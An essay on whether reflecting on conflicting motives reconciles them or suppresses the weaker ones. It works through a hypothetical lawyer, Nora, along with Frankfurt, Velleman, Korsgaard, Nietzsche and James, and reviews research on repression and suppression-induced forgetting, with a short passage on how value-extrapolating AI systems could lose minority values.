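# Does reflection reconcile conflicting drives or let the dominant ones suppress the rest?

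## What it means to reconcile a drive or to suppress it

A person's motives often conflict. Someone may want children and also want to be free to travel, when no course of action serves both. People commonly respond by reflecting, which means thinking about their own motives to decide which to act on, keep or change. They often end up less torn. Philosophers, psychoanalysts, experimental psychologists and therapists have all given accounts of what happens to the losing motive. It may have been partly satisfied, the reasons for it may no longer hold, or it may be about as strong as before but suppressed.

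For example, a tax lawyer named Nora works at a firm that expects her at her desk until eight. She has drawn since she was nine and has always wanted to do it properly. This wish is weaker than her commitment to her career. Drawing earns her nothing, nobody at work knows about the wish, and she has few occasions to act on it. The main one is a life-drawing class on Thursday evenings, which she doesn't attend. The two drives conflict for two years. Then she takes a week off, thinks the conflict through, and returns to the firm saying that she feels settled.

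At least five different things could lie behind that report:

- She keeps the wish out of mind. The sketchbooks are in a drawer, she walks home by a street with no art shop in it, and when the thought of drawing comes up she turns to something else.
- She holds the wish back, and it stays active. She has told herself no and means it, but faces fill the margins of her files, and she is short with a friend who left the law to illustrate children's books.
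- She has come to judge drawing less valuable. It now strikes her as a bit childish, and she would say so sincerely.
- She has dropped the wish because a belief under it changed. She had always supposed that her grandfather meant her to carry on his craft. Rereading his letters that week, she found that he had hoped only for her to have an easier life than his. The wish had rested on the old belief, and it went.
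- She has given the wish a share of her time. She now leaves at six on Thursdays.

### The terms

A drive is a lasting motive that pushes a person or a system towards some kind of outcome, whether or not the person endorses it. Two drives conflict only when both affect the same choice. Nora is sharp with the tax authority and gentle with her niece, which is no conflict because these are separate choices. She does face a conflict on Thursday at six, when two of her drives affect the same choice.

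Endorsement is a poor guide to which drive should prevail. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman raised to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of disobedient wants, and this wish for obedience suppresses her reluctance without her noticing. She would endorse the wish for obedience if asked. Friedman doubts that it should prevail, and thinks the woman might govern herself better by acting on her reluctance and revising what she endorses.

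A subagent, or part, is a drive described as if it had beliefs and goals of its own. This is a way of modelling a mind, and using it doesn't require believing that there is a smaller person inside Nora's head. A parliament can be treated as a single body that passes laws, but it is easier to predict its next vote by looking at the members and the deals among them. Similarly, describing drives as subagents is useful when they interact in that sort of way, and adds nothing when they don't.

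Drives are reconciled when their conflict ends and each either has been partly satisfied or has weakened because the person took in a fact that bears on what the drive was for. Nora's Thursday class is an example, and so is the change of heart over her grandfather's letters, even though she never draws again in that version.

Suppression ends open conflict by keeping the losing drive from thought or action, though the drive persists. The word applies whether Nora keeps the thought of drawing out of her mind or thinks of it and holds back. Many psychologists use "suppression" only for deliberate effort and "repression" for a process outside awareness. Erdelyi (2006), in *The unified theory of repression*, calls that distinction false. He points out that the philosopher Herbart, who introduced the term "repression", meant only that some ideas inhibit others in a struggle for consciousness,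 not that the mind was defending itself. The broad sense of "suppression" suits a question about what happens to the losing drive, because the drive persists whether the process is deliberate or outside awareness.

Devaluation is a fall in how much the losing side of a conflict seems to matter, caused by the decision itself. The closest parallel in philosophy is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and declares them sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) uses the fable to argue against judging whether an arrangement is just by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by being shut out of the vineyard, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so because he believes he is shut out, so his opinion can hardly justify excluding him. Nora, unlike the fox, had a choice, but the same problem applies to her. If her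 low opinion of drawing results from her choosing law, she cannot cite it as her reason for that choice.

Elster separates this from deliberate character planning, in which a person sees her options and shapes her wants to fit them. Nora might do that too, by cultivating an interest in the finer points of tax treaties. Elster notes that planners tend to place more value on what they can have, while the fox places less value on what he can't. Colburn treats that as only a tendency and thinks the real difference is covertness, because the fox is necessarily unaware of what explains his change of taste, while the planner can be aware of what explains hers.

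Therapists and many writers on the rationalist forum LessWrong call the resolving of inner conflict "integration." The word can mean that both sides got a hearing and something came of it, or that one side turned out to be mistaken and the person rejected it. Philosophers often use it for a state and leave open how the person got there. *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (Brunning, 2015) describes the integrated mind of philosophical tradition as one that lacks conflict or ambivalence, and all five Noras might claim to have such a mind.

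The difference between reconciling a drive and suppressing it also matters for AI. Some proposals for advanced AI would have a system act on people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer and better. Suppose such a system models Nora's reflection, stops when she feels settled, and records her values. If she feels settled because her drive to draw was suppressed, drawing will be missing from the list even though no one ever concluded that it doesn't matter. Drawing is a minority value for her, meaning one with little weight, few occasions to act on it, or few other drives that support it, and such values are the easiest to lose in this way. An AI that revised its own values could make the same mistake if it took the absence of conflict as proof that the revision had gone well. Writers on therapy and AI alignment already share some of this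 vocabulary, and GreaterWrong's *Subagents* index of forum posts lists pieces on both.

### Four tests

Nora's own report fits every version of her story, so telling them apart requires other evidence. The answers to four questions provide most of that evidence, but any one of them can mislead on its own.

One test for suppression is whether the drive returns under stress or distraction. If something is holding a wish back, the wish should reappear when that restraint is weakened. In the *Republic*, Plato describes a man with a reputation for honesty who restrains his bad desires out of fear for his property, without taming them by reason. When he has other people's money to spend, those desires show themselves strongly. Plato calls him "two men, and not one", while granting that his better desires mostly win. For Nora, the test might come during a week of flu, or the month when her mother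 is in hospital. Psychologists run a related laboratory test when they study ironic rebound, in which a suppressed thought returns, after suppression ends, more often than in a comparison group. If Nora's wish doesn't return during a hard month, that proves little, because the strain may have been too light or nothing may have reminded her of drawing.

One test is whether the drive still influences behaviour without the person noticing. Freud held that a repressed memory cannot ordinarily come to mind but "retains a capacity for effective action" (1907, reprinted in Freudfile's *Definition of Repression*). Nora's sharpness with her illustrator friend could be such an effect. But Nora cannot settle this by looking inward, and an outside observer who expects hidden influence will find it everywhere, even in doodles that people draw because a meeting is dull. The evidence is better if the observer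 commits to a prediction first, for instance that Nora will be short with this friend and with none of the others who left the firm.

The easiest thing to check from outside is whether the drive gets any satisfaction, since Nora either draws or doesn't. But in a late passage that Freudfile also quotes, Freud describes an instinct that finds its normal outlet closed and breaks through elsewhere as a "substitutive satisfaction", a symptom that the conscious self neither agreed to nor understands. Faces drawn in the margin of a tax file might be satisfaction of that kind, and it would be odd to call them a reconciliation. For reconciliation, Nora should know about the satisfaction and allow it. A lack of satisfaction doesn't prove suppression either, since the Nora who read her grandfather's letters has no desire left to satisfy. How large a share a weak drive ought to get is a separate question,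 and it depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several drives' preferences into one choice.

Freud's 1915 essay, as Bibliomania's *Repression* summarises it, treats continuing effort as a mark of repression, because holding an impulse down takes a "persistent expenditure of force" that lifting the repression saves. The detour round the art shop is a small expenditure of this sort. But keeping an agreement between drives also takes effort. Nora has to defend her Thursdays against clients, which may be harder than the detour ever was. The difference is whether the effort goes into restraining the wish or into making room for it. A long habit of turning away may also become so easy that she no longer feels it as effort.

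Put together, the answers one would expect look roughly like this.

| What happened to the wish to draw | Returns under stress or distraction? | Unnoticed influence? | Any satisfaction? | Continuing effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of mind | Probably | Possibly | No | Yes, in avoiding it |
| Held back but active | Probably | Yes | No, or only a disguised substitute | Yes, in restraining it |
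| Judged less valuable | Seldom | Little | No | Little, once the judgment has set |
| Dropped after a belief changed | No | No | No, and none missing | No |
| Given a share of time | No sudden return; it has its hours | Little; the influence is open | Yes | Some, in protecting the time |

Devaluation and a change of belief get nearly the same answers in the table: no return, hardly any effort, no drawing. But in a change of belief Nora learned something about the wish, while in devaluation her opinion merely followed her decision. To separate them, one has to vary the opportunity instead of the strain. Suppose the firm offers her a paid year off. If drawing stops seeming childish within the week, her low opinion of it probably came from the decision. If she is indifferent to drawing and thinks of hiking, the wish has more likely gone. Asking her how she formed her opinion may also help, but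 if Colburn is right about covertness, a Nora who had devalued drawing would give some other explanation and believe it.

Suppression is not a fault in itself. Some drives should lose, and a person who holds down an urge to hit someone has no duty to make room for it. Short suppression can also serve a fair settlement between drives. If Nora puts drawing out of her mind until a big case closes, and then goes to the class, she has only postponed it. Putting it aside with no end date is not postponement, but during the first few weeks nobody, including Nora, could tell which she was doing.

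### Why feeling whole is not a fifth test

Nora is the one who was torn, but her sense of being settled doesn't show whether her drives were reconciled or one was suppressed. She feels settled because the open conflict has stopped, and it stops in all five versions. She also has this feeling on a calm Sunday on a footpath, so it isn't evidence about a bad Tuesday in March. A drive could still influence her without her noticing, and she could feel settled whether or not she draws. The feeling is slightly better evidence about effort, since heavy restraint is usually tiring, but she won't notice restraint that has become routine.

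Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher who did much to make wholeness an ideal, writes that a person who makes up his mind can become "an integrated whole" without eliminating the desires he decided against, as long as he dissociates himself from them (quoted in Velleman, *Self to Self*, 2020). So a person can be whole in Frankfurt's sense while the losing desire remains at full strength.

Velleman argues that people find their own mixed feelings frightening because a feeling like anger at a parent threatens to overwhelm the love beside it. He suspects that the desire to be wholehearted may itself be a defence against this fear. If he is right, Nora had a motive to become calm whether or not she resolved anything, and suppressing her wish would have served that motive just as well as coming to terms with it.

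A person can also feel divided after reconciling her drives. A Nora who draws every Thursday may still wince when a colleague makes partner before her, and she may feel thoroughly divided on a Wednesday night with a deadline. She feels less whole than the Nora with the sketchbooks in the drawer, even though her wish to draw is much better satisfied. This is one reason to be wary of the ideal of a mind without ambivalence, which Brunning argues against.

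## Philosophers on agreement and force within the self

Frankfurt thinks people settle inner conflicts in two quite different ways, which is why he can call a person whole while a rejected desire stays at full strength. His essay *Identification and Externality* illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, someone wants to go to a concert and also to see a film on the same evening. She ranks the film second, so she goes to it if the concert has sold out. In the second, a man wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success, but notices in himself a spiteful wish to hurt him. He decides to congratulate him. He doesn't rank the spiteful wish as a second choice, so if the acquaintance has already gone home, he doesn't look for a way to hurt him instead.

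### Ranking a desire and outlawing it

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt calls a spiteful desire an "outlaw". *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005) explains this status. Having a desire, he argues, doesn't give a person a reason to satisfy it. She has to decide whether to identify with the desire or dissociate herself from it. If she identifies with it, she gives it a place in her order of preferences, perhaps a very low one. If she dissociates herself from it, she gives it no place and doesn't count its strength or persistence as a reason for anything.

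A person can identify with a desire without approving of it. Frankfurt allows that people accept some of their desires in "weary resignation", and Holton (2009), in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes on Frankfurt, describes identification as acceptance. So Nora could think that her wish to draw is slightly ridiculous and still identify with it, as long as she would count it as some reason to draw on an evening when the firm didn't need her.

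For Frankfurt, outlawing a desire makes a person whole because the desire no longer counts as part of him. Before the spiteful man decides, both desires are his, so he is divided. Once he rejects the spite, the conflict is between him and the spite, not within him. If the spite later overpowers him, it has a tyrant's power but no authority. He then acts against his will, but he is still whole.

Frankfurt writes that a person who rejects a desire will "try to suppress it or rid himself of it entirely". If he only ranks the desire low, he may still satisfy it later.

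Outlawing one side of a conflict does not help someone who cannot renounce either. Frankfurt's example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commands, and who loves both. Frankfurt thinks such a man betrays himself whichever he chooses, and that in a sense the person he had been no longer exists afterwards. Velleman finds this hard to square with the legend, in which Agamemnon goes home and his wife murders him. Much of the story's power depends on her killing the same man who made the choice.

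### The Rat Man

Velleman's main objection in *Identification and Identity* (2001, reprinted in *Self to Self*) is that outlawing a desire looks more like an illness than a cure. His evidence is Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately and also hated him violently. He would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it. Freud attributed this to a split in the patient's personality between a self that loved and a self that hated.

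Freud traced the patient's illness to the way the patient handled his conflicting feelings. The patient had acknowledged his love and repressed his hatred. Because the two feelings never mixed, both remained at full strength. The case therefore supports Frankfurt less than it first seems to, even though the patient is badly divided and suffers for it.

The man was still aware of most of his hostile thoughts, but he had repressed them by disconnecting them from what they meant. He often imagined harm coming to his father, and insisted that these were only "trains of thought", not wishes. He turned his anger on Freud and on himself. When he first described the worst of his thoughts, he broke off to assure Freud that they were entirely foreign to him. Another time he said that he clearly remembered committing a criminal act but did not recognise himself as its author.

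Velleman argues that the patient treated his own desire much as Frankfurt recommends. The patient declared it alien and refused it any standing, and he became ill.

Velleman acknowledges a gap in this argument. The Rat Man hid his hatred from himself, whereas Frankfurt wants a person to reject a desire consciously. Velleman suspects that consciously rejecting the hatred would hardly have been healthier. He cites the psychoanalytic theorist Morris Eagle, who holds that repression aims to make a feeling "not mine" and that pushing it out of awareness is only the usual means. If Eagle is right, the conscious rejection Frankfurt recommends has the same aim as repression. Velleman adds that his moral doesn't depend on Freud's theory, because common sense also supports it. Anger at someone we love stays raw when we keep it apart from everything else we feel about them, and letting it mix with those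 feelings makes it manageable.

Velleman also explains why disowning a feeling can pass for self-knowledge. Sartre described a café waiter who acts as though he were only a waiter, a machine for carrying trays. Velleman thinks a son who is afraid of hating his parents can do something similar by imagining that he *is* his love for them. "Identifying" with the love is then make-believe, which he keeps up to hold off the hatred.

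All this counts strongly against what the Rat Man did, but less against Frankfurt, because the Rat Man never tried the treatment Frankfurt prescribes. He both disowned his hatred and misread it, and one case can't show which of these harmed him.

The best answer open to Frankfurt starts from an example in his lecture. A father who has always had a joyful relationship with his son is suddenly struck by a desire to kill him. The desire is unconnected to anything else in his life, and it revolts him. Frankfurt thinks it would be preposterous to say that the father has a weak reason to shoot his son, which his stronger reasons outweigh. If that is right, the father shouldn't rank this desire at all, since even in last place it would be something to act on if everything above it failed. Frankfurt also says that a wild impulse may reveal something significant about a person's unconscious, so the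 father could study the desire, or take it to a doctor, without counting it as a reason to act.

This answer depends on a distinction that Frankfurt tends to blur, between admitting that a feeling is one's own and counting it as a reason. The Rat Man could have admitted that he hated his father while denying that this gave him any reason to harm him. He would then have accepted his hostility, as Velleman wanted, and refused it any authority, as Frankfurt wanted. But Frankfurt would have to give up his claims that the father with the lethal desire doesn't "really want" to kill, and that someone who renounces an inclination and struggles against it is no longer responsible for its still being there. Such claims offer the same sort of disclaimer that the Rat Man was seeking.

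Frankfurt's lecture also makes the answer harder to defend. He compares resisting an unacceptable desire with an immune response. The resistance may start without the person knowing it, and it puts up "barriers of repression and inhibition". So he doesn't always require the conscious rejection that was supposed to distinguish his advice from the patient's illness.

He also sets up the example so that the father's relationship with his son cannot explain the desire. Real hatred of a father usually has a history, and so does Nora's wish to draw. She can find out what explains the wish only by attending to it for a while, which is harder once she has declared that it isn't hers. It matters a good deal whether she outlaws the wish after examining it or to avoid examining it.

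Some attitudes worth having may require mixed feelings. In *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, Lippitt (2015) argues that one important kind of forgiveness, of oneself or others, inherently involves ambivalence, which an ideal of wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects more broadly that the ideal turns ambivalence into a character defect, and proposes humility about a self that is multiple and precarious.

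### Combat or a constitution

Frankfurt and Velleman both assume that there is someone who can accept or reject a desire. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, asks who that could be. She criticizes what she calls the Combat Model, in which reason and passion are two forces fighting for control of a person. If the stronger force simply wins, she argues, the resulting action is no more the person's own doing than a blush is. If the person chooses between the two, we have to explain who she is apart from both of them and on what basis she chooses. Defenders of reason say that she should prefer it because passion is blind and changeable, but someone who weighs merits this way has already sided with reason.

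Korsgaard's alternative is the Constitutional Model, which she takes from Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. Each part of the soul has a different job. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or refuses it, and spirit, the part that feels anger and indignation, carries out the decision. This happens even without conflict, so a thirsty person who drinks has in effect said yes to her thirst. An action belongs to the whole person when it results from this procedure, just as a war belongs to Sparta only if Sparta's rulers ordered the attack. If reason overrules a passion, the person should go along with reason because she identifies with her constitution, not with the winning side, and her constitution gives reason the job of ruling.

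Under such a constitution, Nora's wish to draw is like a petition for a new road that the city has refused. The rulers considered the petition and had the right to refuse it, and the townspeople can submit it again next year. Korsgaard points out that even bad decisions of this kind bind people. A jury's acquittal stands even if later evidence shows that the accused was guilty, and the winner of an election takes office even if somebody else would have done the job better. People need a procedure they will stand by, because without one they couldn't act together.

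This leaves open whether a constitution could itself keep one part permanently in charge at the expense of the rest. Korsgaard's reading of Plato suggests that it could. A legislature can pass an unjust law by the proper procedure, and she thinks the same is true of a soul. One of Plato's bad constitutions is the oligarchic soul, that of the man already described who restrains his desires out of fear for his property. He acts on a principle, but he suppresses his expensive desires because they are unprofitable, without judging that it would be bad to satisfy them. Korsgaard compares him to the rich ruling over discontented workers.

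Nora could govern herself in much the same way. Suppose she considers every wish she has and judges each one by what it would do for her career. She considers her wish to draw every week and always rejects it.

Korsgaard objects that the oligarchic soul's unity depends on luck, since it lasts only until a strong enough temptation comes along. She argues that nobody can decide in advance to be a person who will fall apart under certain conditions, because that would be only a conditional commitment to being a person at all. This is a fair objection to an insecure ruling part, but it doesn't apply to a secure one. In Plato's tyrannical soul, a single obsession makes everything else serve it. Korsgaard concedes in a footnote that this soul's problem isn't contingent unity. She suggests, in what she calls only a sketch, that the tyrant is more like a psychotic who can organise his whole life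 around a delusion at the cost of his grip on reality. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, a critique of her later book on the subject, argues that her account fails to explain how evil actions and evil people are possible.

A soul with no ruling part works badly too. Plato's democratic soul gives each desire its turn, as though by lot. Korsgaard illustrates this with a student called Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He notices a book in a shop, but on his way to look at it he meets a friend and goes off for a beer. He leaves the bar before the beer arrives because the noise has given him a headache, and by then he can't study either. He has given way to every desire in turn, but equal turns alone have not reconciled his desires, and hardly any of them have been satisfied.

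Korsgaard's discussion of Kant offers a better safeguard. She argues that a person who acts on a principle has to treat it as provisionally universal, meaning that it covers every case of a certain kind unless there is a good reason for an exception. Someone who meets an exception must then revise the principle. If Nora's principle is to stay late whenever the firm wants her, two miserable years might be a reason to revise it. But her reason decides what counts as a good reason. If she already measures everything by her career, she won't see the misery as an objection, or will take it as a sign that she should work harder. Korsgaard says that reason should rule for the good of the whole person, but she gives the other parts no way to show that it has stopped doing so.

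### Nietzsche's six methods

Nietzsche doubted that the part in charge was ever impartial. In section 109 of *Daybreak* (1881), he lists six methods of mastering a violent drive:

- Avoid occasions for satisfying it, for longer and longer stretches, until it withers.
- Satisfy it only at fixed times, so that there are quiet intervals in between.
- Indulge it without limit until it becomes disgusting. Nietzsche warns that this usually ends as it did for the rider who rode his horse to death and broke his own neck.
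- Attach a painful thought to the idea of satisfying it, such as the thought of the devil or of being a slave to an appetite, until the idea itself hurts.
- Divert the energy into hard work or a new pleasure, or feed the other drives so well that little is left for this one.
- Weaken the whole body, as ascetics do when they starve their sensuality and often ruin their reason along with it.

Nietzsche says that nobody freely chooses to use these methods. The wish to master a drive comes from a rival drive, such as a longing for peace, a fear of disgrace, or love, and the intellect is only the rival's blind instrument. When "we" (the quotation marks are Nietzsche's) think we are complaining about a drive, one drive is really complaining about another.

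If Nietzsche is right, Frankfurt's person who takes sides and Korsgaard's reason that rules for the whole are both names for whichever drive is dominant. Korsgaard could reply that this brings back the Combat Model and loses the person who acts, though Nietzsche would probably not mind. But he offers the claim as an observation about people who struggle with themselves, and he doesn't show that the intellect could never do more than serve a drive. Someone who gives up a wish after discovering that it rested on a mistake, as Nora did with her grandfather's letters in one version of her story, looks like a counterexample. To answer it, Nietzsche would have to find another drive that made her willing to believe the letters.

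Reconciling a drive differs from suppressing it even if there is no neutral judge, because the methods treat the losing drive so differently. Fixed times give it regular satisfaction, whereas avoidance gives it none. But Nietzsche remarks that a person who has got used to fixed times may be able to move on to avoidance. Nora's Thursday class could therefore be a lasting settlement or the first stage of suppressing the wish, and we would need to watch for some months whether she kept going to tell which.

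### James and the more inclusive side

William James thought that conflicting ideals can never all be satisfied. Some part of the ideal has to be "butchered", as he puts it, and the philosopher's job is to say which part. *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891) is mostly about a society of people with competing ideals, but some of its examples concern one person. A man can't both drink his wine and keep his nerves in good condition, or follow his fancy for both Amelia and Henrietta.

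Unlike Frankfurt, James thinks that any demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake unless someone can point to another demand that conflicts with it. He would have to say that the father's desire to kill his son has some claim, though the son's wish to live and the father's own love far outweigh it. Frankfurt finds that absurd. James could answer that admitting the claim doesn't change what the father should do, and that a person who gets used to disqualifying desires will eventually disqualify one that should have been considered. Frankfurt's view seems to fit the murderous impulse better, while James's seems to fit the wish to draw.

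James says that when demands conflict, we should satisfy as many as possible and rank highest the ideals that destroy the fewest others. Since some demands must lose, he hopes for the victory of "the more inclusive side", which does some justice to the losers' interests even as it wins. He tells people to invent ways of realising their own ideals that also satisfy the demands of others. Leaving work at six on Thursdays is a small example.

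But satisfying the most demands and doing justice to the losers can lead to different choices. Nora's career serves many of her wants, including money, standing and the good opinion of her colleagues. Drawing is a single want, and it gets one evening a week, Thursday. Counting demands may well lead her to give that evening to her career too, whereas doing the losing side some justice would mean keeping it for drawing. James doesn't say how much justice is enough, and formal bargaining rules are attempts to fix the amount.

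### What each view predicts about the losing drive

These views are mostly about how people ought to settle a conflict or what they are doing when they try, but each has implications for the drive that loses. Suppose Nora has decided in favor of the firm and doesn't draw.

Frankfurt commits himself to the least. Her wish to draw might fade, stay strong, or overcome her one night, and she could still have been whole when she decided. But his view does imply that if she only ranked drawing second, she can be expected to draw when an evening unexpectedly comes free. If she outlawed it, she can be expected to do something else, even though she still has the wish.

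Velleman would expect an outlawed wish to keep its strength, because nothing else in her has had a chance to modify it. He would also expect it to come out elsewhere, for example in her temper with the illustrator friend. If she admits the wish, he would expect both sides to change. She might feel less bitter about wanting to draw and more doubtful about wanting her career, but he would not expect her to feel settled.

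On Korsgaard's view, the outcome depends on how Nora governs herself. If she suppresses any desire that doesn't benefit her, she may manage for years and then lose control when a temptation is strong enough. If she decides for the good of her whole self, the wish should return from time to time as a proposal that she can refuse or grant without much upheaval.

Nietzsche would look at the rival drive. If Nora gave up drawing because she feared disgrace at the firm, her wish to draw should return once she makes partner and has less to fear, even though she has learned nothing new about drawing. But if she has avoided every occasion to draw for long enough, the wish may have withered and may not return.

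James would expect trouble for as long as Nora passes up an available arrangement that satisfies more of her wishes. He writes that every system of rules holds down some goods, which go on "rumbling and grumbling in the background" until they can get free. A Thursday drawing class should then quiet her wish to draw better than any amount of resolve. He could be wrong, since one evening a week might remind her how much she likes drawing and leave her more torn than a flat refusal would have.

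## Repression and the deliberate forgetting of memories

Velleman and James both expect a wish that Nora disowns or holds down to cause trouble later. Freud had a theory of how this happens, and psychologists have spent most of a century trying to test it. Their results are easy to misread, because people use the word "repression" for three different claims:

- A process outside awareness keeps an unacceptable wish, and the memories attached to it, from becoming conscious. This is Freud's claim.
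- Some people habitually report little distress while their bodies show a good deal of it. Personality psychologists call this repressive coping.
- People can deliberately stop themselves from recalling something, and afterwards they find it harder to recall. Memory researchers call the result suppression-induced forgetting.

Any of these could be true even if the others were false.

### Freud's mechanism

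In his 1909 lectures in Massachusetts, Freud described a young woman who had grown fond of her sister's husband and took the feeling for family affection. The sister fell ill and died. As the young woman stood at the bedside, it occurred to her that he was now free and could marry her. The thought horrified her, and a moment later it was gone. She developed severe hysterical symptoms, and by the time Freud treated her she had completely forgotten both the scene and, unlike the Rat Man, the thought itself.

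Freud explained such cases as a sequence of steps, though in *The Psychology of the Dream Processes*, a chapter of his book on dreams, he complained of having to describe simultaneous events one after another. First, a wish conflicts with what the person can accept about herself. The conflict is painful, and turning the idea away from consciousness ends the pain. Bibliomania's summary of his 1915 essay divides this step into two stages. In "primal repression", the idea that represents an instinct never becomes conscious and stays fixed in that form. "Repression proper" then removes later thoughts that derive from the idea or have become linked to it. That could explain why the young woman forgot the whole scene at the bedside and not only the wish.

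The wish doesn't weaken, so keeping it repressed takes continuing effort. Eventually it surfaces in disguised form, as a symptom, a dream or a slip of the tongue. Freud called this the return of the repressed.

He illustrated it by asking his audience to imagine a man who laughs and shuffles his feet during the lecture. Three or four strong listeners throw him out and set their chairs against the door. He then shouts and bangs on it, and disturbs the lecture more than he did from inside. The chairman goes out to talk to him, and the audience lets him back in on a promise of better behaviour.

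Freud said that once a patient is conscious of a repressed wish, she may accept all or part of it, redirect it towards some higher aim, or reject it by a deliberate judgment. Rejecting it this way resembles Frankfurt's outlawing, except that she has to know exactly what she is rejecting. Freud thought conscious judgment could control a wish where repression could not.

### The search for evidence

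In 1990 the psychologist David Holmes reviewed about sixty years of attempts to demonstrate repression in the laboratory and concluded that no controlled experiment supported it. Many experimenters had obtained results compatible with repression but hadn't ruled out other explanations. The results don't refute Freud either, because his followers never agreed on what behaviour would show that a person had *not* repressed something.

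Gleaves (1996), in *Evidence for "Repression"*, examined how people had used Holmes's review as evidence against recovered memories of childhood sexual abuse. The review is weak evidence against them because experimenters could not ethically expose people to anything like abuse, and abuse might cause repression even if mild laboratory stress does not.

The argument over recovered memories grew out of court cases in the 1990s. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, a 2025 review, describes how some patients in therapy came to remember abuse they had known nothing about beforehand, and sometimes falsely accused relatives. Some therapists believed that the patients had stored the memories intact but inaccessible for years. Memory researchers warned that suggestive therapy can create memories of events that never happened, and noted that people generally remember traumatic events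 well.

Henry Otgaar and colleagues argued in 2019 that belief in repressed memories persisted and was perhaps spreading. Brewin (2020), in *Tilting at Windmills*, replied that their criticism was misdirected because, in his analysis, none of the major publications that mention repressed memories endorsed a theory of unconscious repression. He also noted that patients recover memories in therapies that use no suggestive techniques, and that these memories may be genuine, false or a mixture, whatever mechanism explains the forgetting. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists*, disputed his analysis and maintained that the idea remains current in clinics, courts and universities. A 2025 survey, *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs*, supports them, at least among British trauma therapists.

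Brewin seems right that a recovered memory can be genuine, but this does little to support Freud's theory. A person may fail to think of something for years through ordinary forgetting, or because she avoids reminders of it. Even if a memory came back intact, that wouldn't show it had been causing symptoms in the meantime, which is the part of the theory that would matter to Nora. Erdelyi defends repression by broadening the definition to cover both losing access to a memory and elaborating it with distortions and false additions. Experiments support both, but people can lose or distort a memory without it continuing to affect them unconsciously.

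### Reporting calm under stress

Repressive coping is easier to study, because an experimenter can compare what people report with what their bodies do. Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson (1979), in *Low-anxious, high-anxious, and repressive coping styles*, used one questionnaire to measure anxiety and another to measure defensiveness, in effect how far people claim to be implausibly virtuous. They used the term "repressors" for men who reported low anxiety but were highly defensive, and distinguished them from men who scored low on both. They then gave 40 male college students a phrase-association task and recorded heart rate, electrical changes in the skin and muscle tension in the forehead. They also measured the men's response times, avoidance of the phrases' content and speech disruption.

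The repressors were more stressed on all six measures than the men who were low on both scales, though they had reported less anxiety at the start. Men who said they were fairly anxious fell in between. The sample was small, but the result is a clear case of people saying they are untroubled while their bodies show stress.

The repressors may have been aware of their distress but unwilling to mention it. *Repressive coping and verbal autonomic response dissociation* (1992) tested people in public and in private. The repressors' heart rates rose by more than their reported feelings would suggest, but only in public. If an unconscious process were hiding the distress from them, we would expect the same gap in private. *Repressive coping style and positive self-presentation* (2003), a review of 59 studies, also examines how much of the repressive style is a wish to look good. Nora tells her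 colleagues at the firm that she feels settled, but she may say so because she wants to look good to them.

### Blocking a memory on purpose

Experiments on deliberate suppression give firmer results, though the early ones used word pairs rather than personal memories. Anderson and Green introduced the think/no-think task in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (2001) and proposed it as a model for repression.

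Participants first learn pairs of words, such as "waffle" and "maple", until the first word tends to bring the second to mind. Then they see some of the first words again, one at a time. If the word is green, they recall its partner. If it is red, they keep looking at it but try to stop the partner from coming to mind. The remaining pairs serve as a baseline, and participants don't see their first words during this phase. Finally, the experimenters test memory for all the pairs. If people recall fewer of the blocked words than of the baseline words, then blocking caused more forgetting than the passage of time alone.

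In one version of the final test, participants see "waffle" again. In the other, they get a new hint, such as "tree" with the letter M. Someone who can't recall "maple" from "waffle" may only have lost the link between the two words, perhaps because another thought has replaced it. If they can't recall "maple" from "tree" either, that is better evidence that the memory of the word itself is less accessible.

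Anderson and Green found forgetting on both versions of the test in each of three experiments, and it increased with the number of times people had blocked a word, up to sixteen. Niczyporuk (2025) notes in a review, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, that the forgetting persisted when Anderson and Green paid participants for each correct answer, so participants were probably not just withholding answers. Brain-imaging studies suggest that regions of the prefrontal cortex reduce activity in the hippocampus, which is needed for retrieving memories, through a process much like the one that stops a movement already begun. The process is not very precise, because people also remember unrelated things less well if they saw them close to a blocking attempt.

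*Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (Nair and Reddy, 2026) describes an experiment in which blocking memories of visual objects reduced activity in the visual cortex and weakened the memories' unconscious influence on later perception. Freud's theory of the return of the repressed would lead us to expect that influence to survive. He could answer that nobody has a forbidden wish about a picture of an object, and Nair and Reddy also distinguish laboratory suppression from repression. They describe the laboratory effect as "graded, effortful, and typically partial", while repression is supposed to put whole experiences out of reach for years.

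### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

The effect is small. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025) combined 500 results from 120 studies and estimated it at between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. People recalled about 6 percentage points fewer blocked words than baseline words when they saw the original cue, and 5 to 6 fewer when they saw a new one. Results differed widely between studies. The effect was larger for personal memories and worries about the future than for words or pictures, and Nora's thoughts of drawing are more like a personal memory than like the word "maple".

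Some researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues failed to find it in three experiments, reported in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm* (2006). For *Suppression-induced forgetting* (2023), Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues fixed their methods and analysis in advance and tested 150 people over video calls. The effect was 0.03 standard deviations with the original cue and 0.06 with a new one. They calculated that the original-cue data were about eight times as likely if blocking had no effect as if it had one, and the new-cue data about six times as likely. They acknowledge that running the task online may have affected the results.

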